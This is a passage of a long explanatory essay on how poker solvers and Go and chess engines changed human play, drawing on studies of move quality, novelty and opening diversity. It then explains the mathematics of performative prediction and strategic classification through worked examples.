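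His winnings cannot settle the question either. In *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (2020), Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues describe a simulation of 900 equally skilled players who each played 200,000 hands. Every player had a true win rate of 30 mbb per hand, so with a €1 big blind, each had an expected profit of €6,000. The luckiest finished more than €15,000 ahead and the unluckiest about €5,000 behind. McKenzie estimates that live games run at about 20 hands an hour, so a professional playing live for 2,000 hours a year would need five years to play 200,000 hands.

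Records of individual decisions would be better evidence. Ideally, a researcher would follow the same players before and after they began using a solver, and compare their choices with its recommendations. There seems to be no published study that does this, or even one that compares poker players in general before and after solvers became common.

The nearest study is a bachelor's thesis, *The Pre-Flop Game in Online Poker* (Kreiß, 2016). Kreiß compared betting before the flop in about 15 million online hands from 2009 and about 15 million from 2015, all at tables of three to six players with big blinds of $1 or $2. The table gives the share of players who chose each action.

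| Action | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise at the first decision | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| Call at the first decision | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Fold at the first decision | 69.3% | 64.9% |
| Fold to a re-raise after raising | 38.5% | 51.7% |

Players in 2015 raised more, so they must have been raising with weaker hands on average, and they gave up more often when an opponent reraised. The sample of hands is too large for chance to plausibly explain these differences. Kreiß concluded that play had clearly changed but was less sure it had improved, because the strategy advice he consulted recommended folding often and players were folding less.

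We cannot learn much about solvers from these changes, because the later hands date from July 2015 onwards, when PioSOLVER had only just gone on sale. Players were already becoming more aggressive and entering more pots, so solvers may not explain every later change in the same direction.

Several other developments may also have changed the games in these years. Membership of one large training site, PokerStrategy.com, grew from 1.8 million in 2008 to more than 7 million in 2015. Chiswick pointed to the American government's action against the major online poker sites in April 2011, after which many weak recreational players could no longer take part. Their absence could have made the average opponent tougher even if nobody had learned anything. Frontier Economics' *Why poker players are thinking like economists* describes a new generation of online "maths" players who relied more on probabilities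 than on reading people. Its example is a tournament winner from 2007.

Kreiß's thesis therefore helps date the changes but does not explain them. The best evidence for solver influence comes from professionals who name particular plays, such as overbetting, that they say were rare among people until programs showed that they worked. The spread of these plays is harder to explain by a change in who was playing.

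### Better poker, or a worse game?

Lopusiewicz regards solvers as another step in a long arms race. He told Romer that top online players such as Doug Polk had used software to find weaknesses in their opponents' past play, and that some objected only when other people got better tools. He sells PioSOLVER, so he has a financial interest in this view, but there is a good argument for it, because players want to win money and a solver shows them how to make fewer costly mistakes.

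On this view, exploitability is still a sound measure of a poker player's skill. Unlike a pupil drilled for a test, she can improve her score only by becoming harder to beat. Her knowledge earns her less because other players have it too, as would happen with any skill in a competitive game.

Polk, who largely retired in 2017 after winning tens of millions of dollars, told Romer that solvers had "killed the soul of the game". In his view, poker used to reward the most creative problem-solver and now rewards whoever can memorise and apply the most. Boeree, who retired in 2019, also felt that some of the magic had gone once the mystery was solved. People who play partly for the pleasure of working things out or reading an opponent can lose that pleasure even while their results improve.

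Reading opponents may also matter less for reasons other than solvers. In an interview with Card Player, two commentators agreed that physical tells still exist but that players have become good at masking them, some with scarves and glasses. Software that tracked opponents online had already turned part of the reading into statistics.

Tournament entries are a rough test of whether poker has become worse. Boeree told Scientific American that poker had been booming since the Covid pandemic and that the World Series of Poker had drawn a record number of players the previous year. "So clearly it has not killed the game," she said. This is good evidence that solvers did not drive most people away. But many entrants may never have studied with a solver, or may be playing for reasons such as the prize money or a trip to Las Vegas, so attendance could rise even if top professionals enjoyed the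 game less.

Live attendance figures also leave out online poker, where people worry about opponents using the technology during a hand. Card Player reports that some players have quit online poker because they are convinced bots have made the games unbeatable. Some may have moved to live tournaments and increased attendance there.

Galfond's advice tests Polk's complaint more directly. He tells players to study solvers seriously but not to copy them, because people cannot carry out the whole strategy. A solver may bet a hand on the flop because the hand will be a useful bluff if certain cards come later. A player who copies the bet but doesn't make the later bluff may do worse than if she had checked. He recommends working out why the solver makes a play, simplifying the strategy, and departing from it when an opponent makes mistakes. In Alice and Bob's game, for example, if Alice never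 bluffs, Bob gives up 25 per hand by sticking to the equilibrium instead of always folding.

Players disagree more about what to do against equals. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, told Scientific American that he makes fewer exploitative adjustments against people he thinks are as good as he is, because each adjustment leaves him open to exploitation too. Galfond would still look for mistakes, because he thinks a human attempt at equilibrium always has weaknesses. He argues that a player who refuses to adjust gives up chances to exploit her opponent without becoming unexploitable herself. Nobody seems to have tested which approach earns more between strong players, and a test would have to be very long because luck affects the results.

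If Galfond is right, at least about weaker opponents, then memory has not replaced creativity and judgement as completely as Polk suggests, because a player still has to work out what an opponent is doing wrong. Galfond calls exploits "where the real fun and big edges are", so at least one player of the older generation still seems to find in the game what Polk misses.

But his advice also shows how solver study could become a Goodhart problem for an individual player. A player who wants to win may start judging herself by how closely she matches the solver, especially if a training program grades every decision. Her grade would be closely related to her winnings against a perfect opponent, but against the people she actually plays, she could raise it by giving up profitable exploits. Exploitability would be just as accurate a measure as before, but she would be using it for the wrong purpose.

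## What Go and chess engines did to human play

Several research groups have compared Go players' decisions before and after engines arrived, but nobody seems to have done the same for poker players and solvers. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Both players can see everything, so a list of moves is a complete record of the game. One collection holds more than 120,000 high-level games, the earliest from before 1600.

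In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. From 2017 anyone could download Go engines stronger than the best professionals. An engine shows the move it rates highest in any position and estimates each side's chance of winning. Professionals soon used engines to review their games. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successors learned by self-play, as poker solvers do.

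### Better scores after 2016

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the freely available engine KataGo. In each position, KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. If the estimates were 55% and 52%, the professional's move was 3 percentage points worse and scored 97 out of 100. The study used only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seemed to have learned from AI mainly in that part.

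Average scores hardly changed in the 66 years to 2016, which the researchers had not expected, but then rose. The analysis allows for each player's usual level, so the rise cannot come simply from stronger newcomers replacing weaker players. Another group later confirmed the improvement by comparing 749,190 moves from before and after the public release of an AI Go program, and found that younger players improved the most. A change that affected everyone equally, such as a new time limit, would not explain the age difference.

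Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if no earlier game in their collection began with the same sequence up to that point. If the first nine moves repeat an old game and the tenth does not, the tenth is the novel move. As the collection grows, the first novel move should come later in the game, and for decades it did. After 2016 and 2017, it suddenly came earlier.

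The novel moves were also better than they used to be. The table gives average scores in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before AI.

| Type of move | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, a professional who left the known path typically paid for it. Afterwards novel moves were almost as good as the rest.

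*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, found that the average move lost 3.5 points. The 0.6-point gain is perhaps a sixth of that, although the two studies cover different players and different parts of the game. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, reads Shin and colleagues' data as evidence of a minimal effect on human performance. The gain may matter less in human games than KataGo's estimates suggest, because they assume that an engine plays the rest of the game. People make bigger mistakes later in the game, so a small early advantage is worth less to them.

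### Copying or learning?

About 40% of the moves in the collection matched KataGo's choice. Professionals might have improved their scores just by memorising more of KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. They first excluded every matching move and found that the remaining moves had improved too.

By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game, so the players faced positions that nobody could have looked up in advance. Their moves between 21 and 50 still improved. So did their replies immediately after an opponent had departed from the engine's choice, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

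To test novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the historical record and dated them just before AI arrived, so that sequences copied from those games would not count as novel. The first novel move still came earlier than it had before AI. This test is weaker than the others because 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, and professionals could have seen many more than that at home.

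Together the tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't show how much players understood. Someone who has absorbed an engine's general preferences will often find its second or third choice in a new position, and those moves also score well. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation cannot be the only explanation.

### Measuring variety

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found only a modest and brief increase in the variety of openings after superhuman AI arrived, even if professionals are now leaving known paths sooner. It covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and concentrates on the first two moves, which largely determine the family of openings that follows. There are 16,902 ways to play these two moves if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Only 256 of them appear in the records, and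 eight account for 90% of games.

Beheim's measure of diversity is the effective number of openings in use:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of games that begin with a particular opening, and the sum runs over all openings. Two equally popular openings give a diversity of 2. If one has 90% of games and the other 10%, the diversity falls to 1.4 because most games use the first. The whole collection has a diversity of 11.1.

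His second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures turnover from one period to the next. If *p* is an opening's share last year, *q* its share this year and *m* the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The divergence is 0 if the shares have not changed and 1 if the two years have no opening in common. Suppose one opening falls from 90% of games to 10% while another rises from 10% to 90%. Diversity is 1.4 in both years, but the divergence is about 0.53. Players can change nearly all their openings without becoming more or less varied. Recent years have far more recorded games than early ones, so Beheim calculated both measures from repeated random samples of 100 games per period.

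Diversity fell from the mid-1980s to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and then rose moderately. Turnover spiked in 2018 and has since returned to pre-AlphaGo levels, and the third to fifth moves followed a similar pattern. No new family of openings appeared. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young Japanese professionals tried radically new openings, most of which had died out by the 1990s.

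The low point in 2012 means players can converge without a superhuman engine. Beheim found that variety since the Second World War was greatest when professionals played in many small communities, and that it declined as these merged into a few large ones. The internet may have contributed by letting everyone see the same good ideas at once. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it is a correlation over a few decades in which much else changed.

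He also offers an explanation for why engines changed the first moves so little. Engines trained without human games came to favour openings that people already used. In his view, professionals had little to correct there because centuries of trial and error had led them to much the same openings.

### Eight moves in a corner

Go players learn standard corner exchanges, called joseki, that are supposed to leave both sides equally well off. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. After the first strong engine became public in February 2017, the top four's share rose to 37%. The most popular new pattern, which almost nobody had played before, reached 18.7% on its own.

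Choi and colleagues also calculated the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same, a measure economists use for market concentration. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, as if professionals had gone from using 200 equally popular patterns to using 20.

The best players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top-ranked tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because an engine gives no reasons for its moves, only a very strong player can work out how to continue after them. Before engines, the best players also had nobody better to learn from.

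These results are compatible with Beheim's because he counted something else. Engines made their first two moves in the same places people already did, but in the fight over each corner that followed, they strongly favoured moves that were new to people. Turnover also measures change only from the year before. If every professional switches to a new pattern in 2018 and keeps playing it, turnover jumps once and then drops back, although nobody has returned to the old pattern.

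Players could use fewer patterns and still score as more novel, because Shin and colleagues compared sequences across the whole board, which has four corners. With only 20 patterns, players could fill the corners in 160,000 ways, more than the number of games in Beheim's sample. A game made from a few standard patterns can therefore be new as a whole. It can also depart from the historical record early if one of those patterns did not exist before 2017.

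Choi and colleagues report that professionals now spend less of their thinking time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game. We would expect this if players had studied the opening with an engine beforehand and had to think for themselves afterwards.

### Studying from an answer key

Professionals' descriptions mostly fit the evidence from corner play. Michelle Kim's *AI Is Rewiring How the World’s Best Go Players Think*, published by MIT Technology Review in February 2026, describes players who train to copy an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they do not understand them. Many players and fans find the resulting openings repetitive, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

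Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told Kim that he had learned Go as an art. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said, in a passage discussed in the chess forum thread *Article* (smatovic, 2026). Like Doug Polk's complaint about poker, his objection is about what makes the game worth playing, and it still applies if players' moves score higher with KataGo.

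Players also learn less from one another. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's governing body for Go, said in the Korean newspaper 세계일보 that the best way to study used to be to play a professional and review the game together afterwards (*프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, 2026). Now most professionals analyse their games with a program such as KataGo, and a long-established study group has declined. Professionals concentrate on the "blue spot", the move the engine rates highest, and try to work out the reason for it.

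Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young hopefuls, worries that some pupils will skip working out answers for themselves. In 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* (2026), he says that an engine is the quickest way to get the right answer, but that children who rely on one before they have a style of their own may end up able to solve only the problems they already know. The same report quotes Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, as saying that AI looks for the answer that wins, but that it also matters to think about why one plays. He said he now wants to play games he can explain.

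Engines give every player the same advice, which makes their openings more alike, but they have also given more people access to first-rate teaching. Women had been shut out of the training circles where the top men studied. Digital Watch reports that they have used AI to close the gap, and that several have reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time.

### The yardstick problem

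Shin and colleagues scored professionals with the same kind of engine the professionals had been studying. Suppose KataGo slightly overrates a certain corner move. Players who learned the move from KataGo would get higher scores, even if they won no more often. Their scores would look like those of players who had really improved.

KataGo is so much stronger than any person that most of its judgements are probably right. A more likely problem is that a move can be best for an engine but not for a human. Phil Galfond warned poker players about copying a solver's bet without being able to make the later bets that justify it. A Go player who plays an engine's move but cannot follow it up has the same problem, even though the move would still get KataGo's top score.

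How often a player matches the engine is an even less reliable guide. Shin Jin-seo, the world's current number one, reportedly plays the engine's choice a little over 37% of the time. The website Live in the Future puts the average professional at 28.5% and attributes both figures to a Korean study from 2022. But about 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' collection, which includes moves from the 1950s, matched KataGo. Compared directly, these rates would imply that the average professional of the past 70 years was better than Shin Jin-seo, which is implausible. The rate must depend heavily on which part of the game researchers include and how they set up the engine.

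In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by measuring style instead of quality. They divide a position into groups of connected stones and areas that both sides are still contesting. Then they add several stones at random, one at a time, and record how each one changes KataGo's forecast of who will control each group and area. Two parts of the board get a strong link if their forecasts tend to change together, especially if the parts are close to each other. They arrange the links in a matrix and call its largest eigenvalue tension. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several fights.

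Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since, close to the level in engine games. Among players of different ranks, tension falls as skill increases, and it is highest in beginners' games because beginners crowd their stones into local fights. Ordinary improvement would therefore be expected to lower tension in professional games, not raise it.

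This is good evidence that professionals play differently, but it does not settle whether they play better. Cerioli and colleagues also use an engine, KataGo, for their measure. They compared its forecasts with those of a second engine, Leela Zero, in 50 positions and found that the two mostly agreed. However, both engines learned by self-play, so they might share some errors.

Cerioli and colleagues point out that a new generation of programs appeared shortly before 2008. But no program beat a top professional on equal terms until 2016, so it is not obvious why professionals would have imitated one eight years earlier. The Korea Baduk Association official explains the recent fighting in the centre of the board differently, saying that people can follow an engine's line for only so long and that fights often break out when they leave it. If so, part of the rise in tension comes from players'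 failure to copy the engine all the way.

To distinguish playing better from playing more like an engine, researchers need results that don't depend on an engine's evaluations. Ordinary ratings are of limited use because they only compare players with one another. If everyone had started using engines in 2017 and improved by the same amount, their ratings would not have changed.

Players who had access to an engine before their opponents did are more informative. Fan Hui, then the European champion, lost five private games to AlphaGo some months before Lee's match. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* (2023), he later told Wired that the games had changed how he saw Go, and his world ranking "skyrocketed". His opponents had no such engine to study, so he was winning more games against people, not just playing moves that an engine would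 rate highly. However, he is only one player, and he might have been improving anyway. The women who reached international finals are a similar case if their opponents had always had good teaching and only the women's access to it changed.

Near the end of a Go game, as Beheim notes, one can calculate perfect play exactly, so nobody has to take the answers on trust. Professionals who had become better at Go in general should make fewer mistakes there too. Shin and colleagues' analysis stopped at move 60, long before this stage. Fewer mistakes in endings would be strong evidence of greater skill. But players may have learned much less from engines about endings than about openings, so a lack of improvement in endings would not rule out real progress in the opening.

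Another possible measure of a player's strength is results against a fixed opponent, which don't depend on how an engine rates the player's moves. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes in *Go lives* as worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the other two. In the last game he had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he won by 11.5 points, according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*. Live in the Future claims that he won by giving up his usual engine-like style.

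Three games cannot establish much, and no professional from before 2016 played KataGo under the same conditions. Lee Sedol, however, can compare the two generations from experience. According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, he described the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo as that between heaven and earth. At the same event, he said Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise as they learn from AI. Shin may simply be more talented, but Lee is critical of what engines have done to Go, so his view that they make people stronger carries some weight.

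A better test would have many professionals play the same version of an engine at the same handicap every few years. Researchers could then see whether people were winning more often. They can no longer get a baseline from before AlphaGo, but they could still learn whether professionals are continuing to improve.

### Chess

Chess players have faced stronger machines for longer than Go players. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Beheim, drawing on other researchers' work, reports a noticeable rise in human skill afterwards, especially among younger players in the early 2000s. Players have kept improving steadily, but the much stronger engines that came later caused no clear jump, and openings have changed gradually. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without human games, ended up playing many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions.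 Beheim found a similar pattern in the first moves of Go.

Engines have had a more visible effect on preparation. Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes how leading chess players often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines both have checked with an engine. Two well-prepared players can follow a line to an equal position and then agree a draw, whereas in Go the second player's compensation includes half a point, so somebody has to win.

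Jacobs reports that draws have become more common among top players. The standard example is the 2018 world championship, in which Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 of their slow games and decided the title with faster ones. This match is poor evidence of a trend, because two cautious, evenly matched players who draw 80% of their games will draw 12 in a row about 7% of the time. To measure the effect of engines, a researcher would have to compare draw rates over many years among players of similar strength, since stronger players may draw more often whatever tools they use.

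Carlsen gave up his title after another exhausting match in 2021 and turned towards faster chess and games with randomised starting positions. Some younger players have kept the ordinary rules but now prepare moves that the engine ranks second or lower, because their opponents are less likely to have studied the replies. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that engines had long considered inferior. Peter Leko, a former championship challenger who was commentating, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to find his replies without preparation from that point and lost the game.

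The reasoning is the same as for exploitative play in poker. An engine rates a move assuming the opponent will find the best reply, but a person who has never seen the position may not find it. As more players memorise the engine's first choices, those moves surprise fewer people and the neglected alternatives become more useful. If a researcher scored Praggnanandhaa's opening with an engine, as Shin and colleagues scored Go professionals, Praggnanandhaa would be marked down for the move that his opponent had not prepared for.

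## The mathematics of a model that changes its own data

Publishing a forecast about people can make it less accurate, because its readers can act on it. A chess engine's rating of a position and an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse don't have this problem, since publishing them has no effect on the position or the moon. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it was about, and so could not be relied on.

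A forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes her death more likely. If a model predicts that a discharged patient is likely to be readmitted within weeks, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps him well.

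### Can a public forecast come true?

A reply to Morgenstern came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present their shared argument in a simple form. Suppose a pollster announces the share of the vote that a candidate will win, and some voters then switch to whoever seems to be losing:

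actual share = 0.6 − 0.2 × announced share

If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 48%. But if she announces 50%, the candidate gets 50%, so the forecast comes true even though it changed people's votes.

Such a forecast exists whenever the result responds continuously to the announcement, without sudden jumps. If the pollster announces 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if she announces 100%, it cannot be higher. So at some announcement between 0% and 100%, inclusive, the result must equal the forecast.

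The economist John Muth built on these proofs in 1961, and some economists hoped the proofs had solved the problem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that they showed only that an accurate public forecast was possible. It also cites critics who think people's reactions are rarely continuous. If the candidate's supporters rally and give her 60% when the poll puts her below half, but stay at home and leave her with 40% otherwise, no announced figure can come true.

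*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can cope with such jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. Our pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 49% or 51%. Over many elections, her forecasts would average 50%, and so would the results. Perdomo's guarantee can also cover many subgroups of people at once, and a forecaster can learn such a rule from data about as quickly as in ordinary forecasting. But his worked-out methods rely on checks that treat nearly identical forecasts, such as 49% and 51%, nearly alike. Anyone who looked only at the 49% forecasts would find that the candidate got 60% every time.

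Perdomo also proves that a forecast can match the outcomes it causes and still be useless. Suppose a newspaper announces the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors react so that the bank fails with exactly that probability. If the newspaper always announces 50%, half the banks fail. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast, but they are no more informative than a coin toss. The newspaper could be right every time by always announcing 0%, in which case no bank would fail, or 100%, in which case every bank would. Depositors would much prefer the first, but the two forecasts are equally accurate.

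### Two meanings of "best"

The 1954 argument shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but not how to find it. Machine-learning researchers mostly ignored the problem until 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues introduced performative prediction. Their framework covers models that make a separate prediction for each person from data about her, such as her income. The model can influence both its input data and the outcome it predicts.

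The framework describes a model by its settings, written θ. Once an institution puts the model to use, people respond, and the institution collects new data with some distribution *D*(θ). The function *D* is called the distribution map. A loss function scores the model on each observation, with lower scores being better, and Risk(θ, *D*) is the average loss of model θ on data *D*. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it brings about:

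PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ))

A stable point is a model that does at least as well as any other on the data it causes, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that it would itself cause. The optimum's performative risk is never higher than a stable point's, but the optimum need not be stable.

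### A festival that forecasts its own crowd

Suppose a music festival announces each year that it expects *t* thousand visitors. People like a crowd, so a higher forecast attracts more of them, and average attendance in thousands is 10 + 0.25*t*. The organiser first announces 0, then always announces the average attendance that the last forecast produced. Her next forecasts are 10, 12.5 and 13.125, and they keep getting closer to 13.33. This is the stable point, because a forecast of 13.33 produces an average attendance of 13.33.

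Now suppose she scores her forecasts with the squared error, (*z* − *t*)²/2, where *z* is the actual attendance. This expands to *z*²/2 − *tz* + *t*²/2. On a fixed set of past data, her choice of *t* doesn't affect *z*²/2, so she might drop that term to save effort and use the shortened loss, *t*²/2 − *tz*. On fixed data, the average attendance minimises both losses, so retraining with either produces the same series of forecasts.

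The two losses differ once the forecast affects attendance. The table omits the part of the squared error due to random variation between years, which we can assume is the same for every forecast.

| Forecast | Average attendance | Squared error | Shortened loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 3.1 | −75.0 |
| 13.33 | 13.33 | 0 | −88.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 12.5 | −100.0 |
| 25 | 16.25 | 38.3 | −93.8 |

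The best forecast under the squared error is still 13.33 thousand. Under the shortened loss it is 20 thousand, although only 15 thousand people then come on average. The shortened loss keeps the term −*tz*, which rewards high attendance, but drops *z*²/2, which would have cancelled this reward. A less accurate forecast therefore scores better because it raises attendance.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower. If the organiser raises her forecast from 13.33 to 20, she fits the existing attendance worse, which raises her shortened loss by 22.2 points. But the higher forecast also attracts 1,670 more people, which lowers the loss by 33.3 points. Overall, her loss falls by 11.1 points even though she has learned nothing new about her visitors.

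She would not find this forecast by retraining. After announcing 20, she would see an average attendance of 15, lower her forecast to 15, and drift back towards 13.33. At 13.33 she would see no reason in the data to change her forecast, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining works in this example because people respond weakly to the forecast. Perdomo and his colleagues proved in 2020 that it converges to a single stable point if

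ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map, is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best value, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and so change the best settings. After *k* rounds of retraining, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the original distance. For the festival, ε is 0.25, and β and γ are both 1 with either loss, so the organiser's distance from 13.33 falls by three-quarters each year.

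Suppose instead that people hate crowds, and attendance is 10 − *t*. A forecast of 5 would come true, as the 1954 proof implies. But an organiser who begins at 0 and retrains will announce 10, then 0, then 10 again, and never reach 5. If she moved only halfway to the new average each time, she would reach 5 in one step. The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining, with full or smaller steps, may also converge when the condition doesn't hold.

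The 2020 paper also limits how far apart a stable point and a performative optimum can be:

distance ≤ 2*L*ε/γ

*L* is the most that the loss can change when an observation moves by one unit. Let *d* be the distance between the stable point and the optimum. On the data at the stable point, switching to the optimum raises the loss by at least γ*d*²/2, because the loss curves upwards. The optimum's loss on the data it produces is no higher than the stable point's, so the shift in the data must offset this increase. The data shift by at most ε*d*, which reduces the loss by at most *L*ε*d*. So γ*d*²/2 cannot exceed *L*ε*d*, and dividing both by γ*d*/2 gives the bound *d* ≤ 2*L*ε/γ.

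For festival forecasts between 0 and 20, the shortened loss has an *L* of 20, so the two points can be at most 10 apart. They are actually 6.67 apart. If people hardly respond to a model, ε is close to zero and the stable point is nearly as good for the institution as the best one.

Researchers have since extended the convergence result to competing institutions, reinforcement learning and generative models trained partly on their own output. The original version fits modern neural networks poorly because their loss does not curve neatly upwards from a single best point. One later version, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, measures sensitivity relative to changes in a model's predictions instead of its settings. This version needs weaker assumptions about the loss and makes sense wherever people respond only to the model's predictions.

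### An unknown response

The organiser could calculate the optimum only because we gave her the formula for attendance. In practice, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the distribution map may be unknown. If an institution can simulate people's responses well, it can retrain in the simulation without affecting anybody. Otherwise it has to deploy models and see how people respond.

An institution can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use, retraining, and seeing whether the new model differs. Confirming that the model is optimal is harder, because the institution would have to know how every alternative would perform after people had responded to it.

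An algorithm does not always have to try every forecast. Suppose the organiser's current forecast is 13.33, and she knows only that attendance changes by at most 250 people for each thousand she adds to or takes off the forecast. On her current data, a forecast of 5 has a shortened loss of about −54. The change in attendance could improve this to −65 at best, which is still worse than the −89 from her current forecast, so she can rule out 5 without trying it. Algorithms that use this reasoning can narrow the search, but they need a reliable upper limit on how strongly people respond.

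Past data may not reveal how people respond to predictions either. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examine cases in which a prediction affects the outcome but not the information it was based on. Suppose a bank predicts default from income alone and charges riskier customers a higher interest rate. Everyone with the same income gets the same prediction and the same rate. If poorer customers default more often, the bank cannot tell how much of the difference comes from their income and how much from the rate it charged them.

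Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the bank could separate the two. If its predictions include some randomness, it can compare similar customers who received different predictions. If it sorts everyone into a few risk classes, it can compare people just above and just below a boundary. And if the model is much more complicated than the real relationship between income and default, its predictions will have quirks that allow similar comparisons. In all three cases, the bank must have kept a record of its predictions, as well as the customers' details and whether they defaulted.

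Ignoring the response can substantially increase a model's loss. In the simplest case, which has the same form as the festival's attendance, the extra loss grows with the square of the response's strength and the square of the change in predictions. A model trained while the organiser was announcing 0 would predict an attendance of 10. If she then announced 10, it would be wrong by 2.5 on average. If she announced 20, it would be wrong by 5, and the extra squared error would be four times as large.

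### Changing the inputs to get a better decision

So far people have responded to a model without trying to influence its decision about them. In strategic classification, they change their inputs to get a better decision. Researchers usually assume that each person knows the rule and chooses the inputs *x*′ that maximise

benefit of the decision at *x*′ − cost of changing from *x* to *x*′

where *x* stands for her original inputs. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 700, because such people have usually repaid. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and she can raise her score by moving debts between cards, at a cost of $5 a point in time and fees. Everyone with a score between 680 and 699 will find it worthwhile to reach 700, so the bank will lend to people whom it meant to refuse.

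A bank that expects this can raise the cut-off to 720. An applicant who starts at 700 can just afford to reach it, and one who starts at 699 cannot, so the bank again lends to exactly the people it wanted. But the applicant who starts at 700 now spends $100 to get a loan she would have got without spending anything if nobody had manipulated their scores. Researchers call this kind of cost social burden, and the bank's measure of accuracy does not include it.

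The calculation assumes that everyone is well informed and perfectly rational. If some people with a score of 700 have never heard of the trick, the higher cut-off shuts them out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, across a broad range of assumptions about people's behaviour, perfect rationality leads the bank to choose the rule with the highest social burden. The assumption also implies, implausibly, that an applicant at 680 gains 20 points while one at 679 does nothing. If even a small fraction of people do not act strategically, there may be no stable point for retraining to reach. A model in which people respond with some random error avoids much of this trouble.

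According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between the two approaches is that strategic classification derives people's behaviour from their interests, whereas performative prediction assumes that the data change smoothly with the model. Strategic classification can therefore predict how people will respond to an entirely new rule, but only if its assumptions about their motives are right.

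People sometimes want an unfavourable prediction. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that high-risk people receive extra care might exaggerate his symptoms to be classed as high-risk. Changes can also be genuine. An applicant who raises her score by paying off her debts may have become more likely to repay.

### How far a platform can move its users

Morgenstern saw that a forecast from a monopoly would have a stronger effect than one of several competing forecasts. *Performative Power* (2022) turns this idea into a measure. Take a platform, a list of changes it could make to its algorithm, and some way to measure how far each user's data would move, such as the change in her probability of clicking on a particular result. The platform's performative power is the average movement across users under whichever change would move them most:

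*P* = maximum over changes *f* of the average over users *u* of distance(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))

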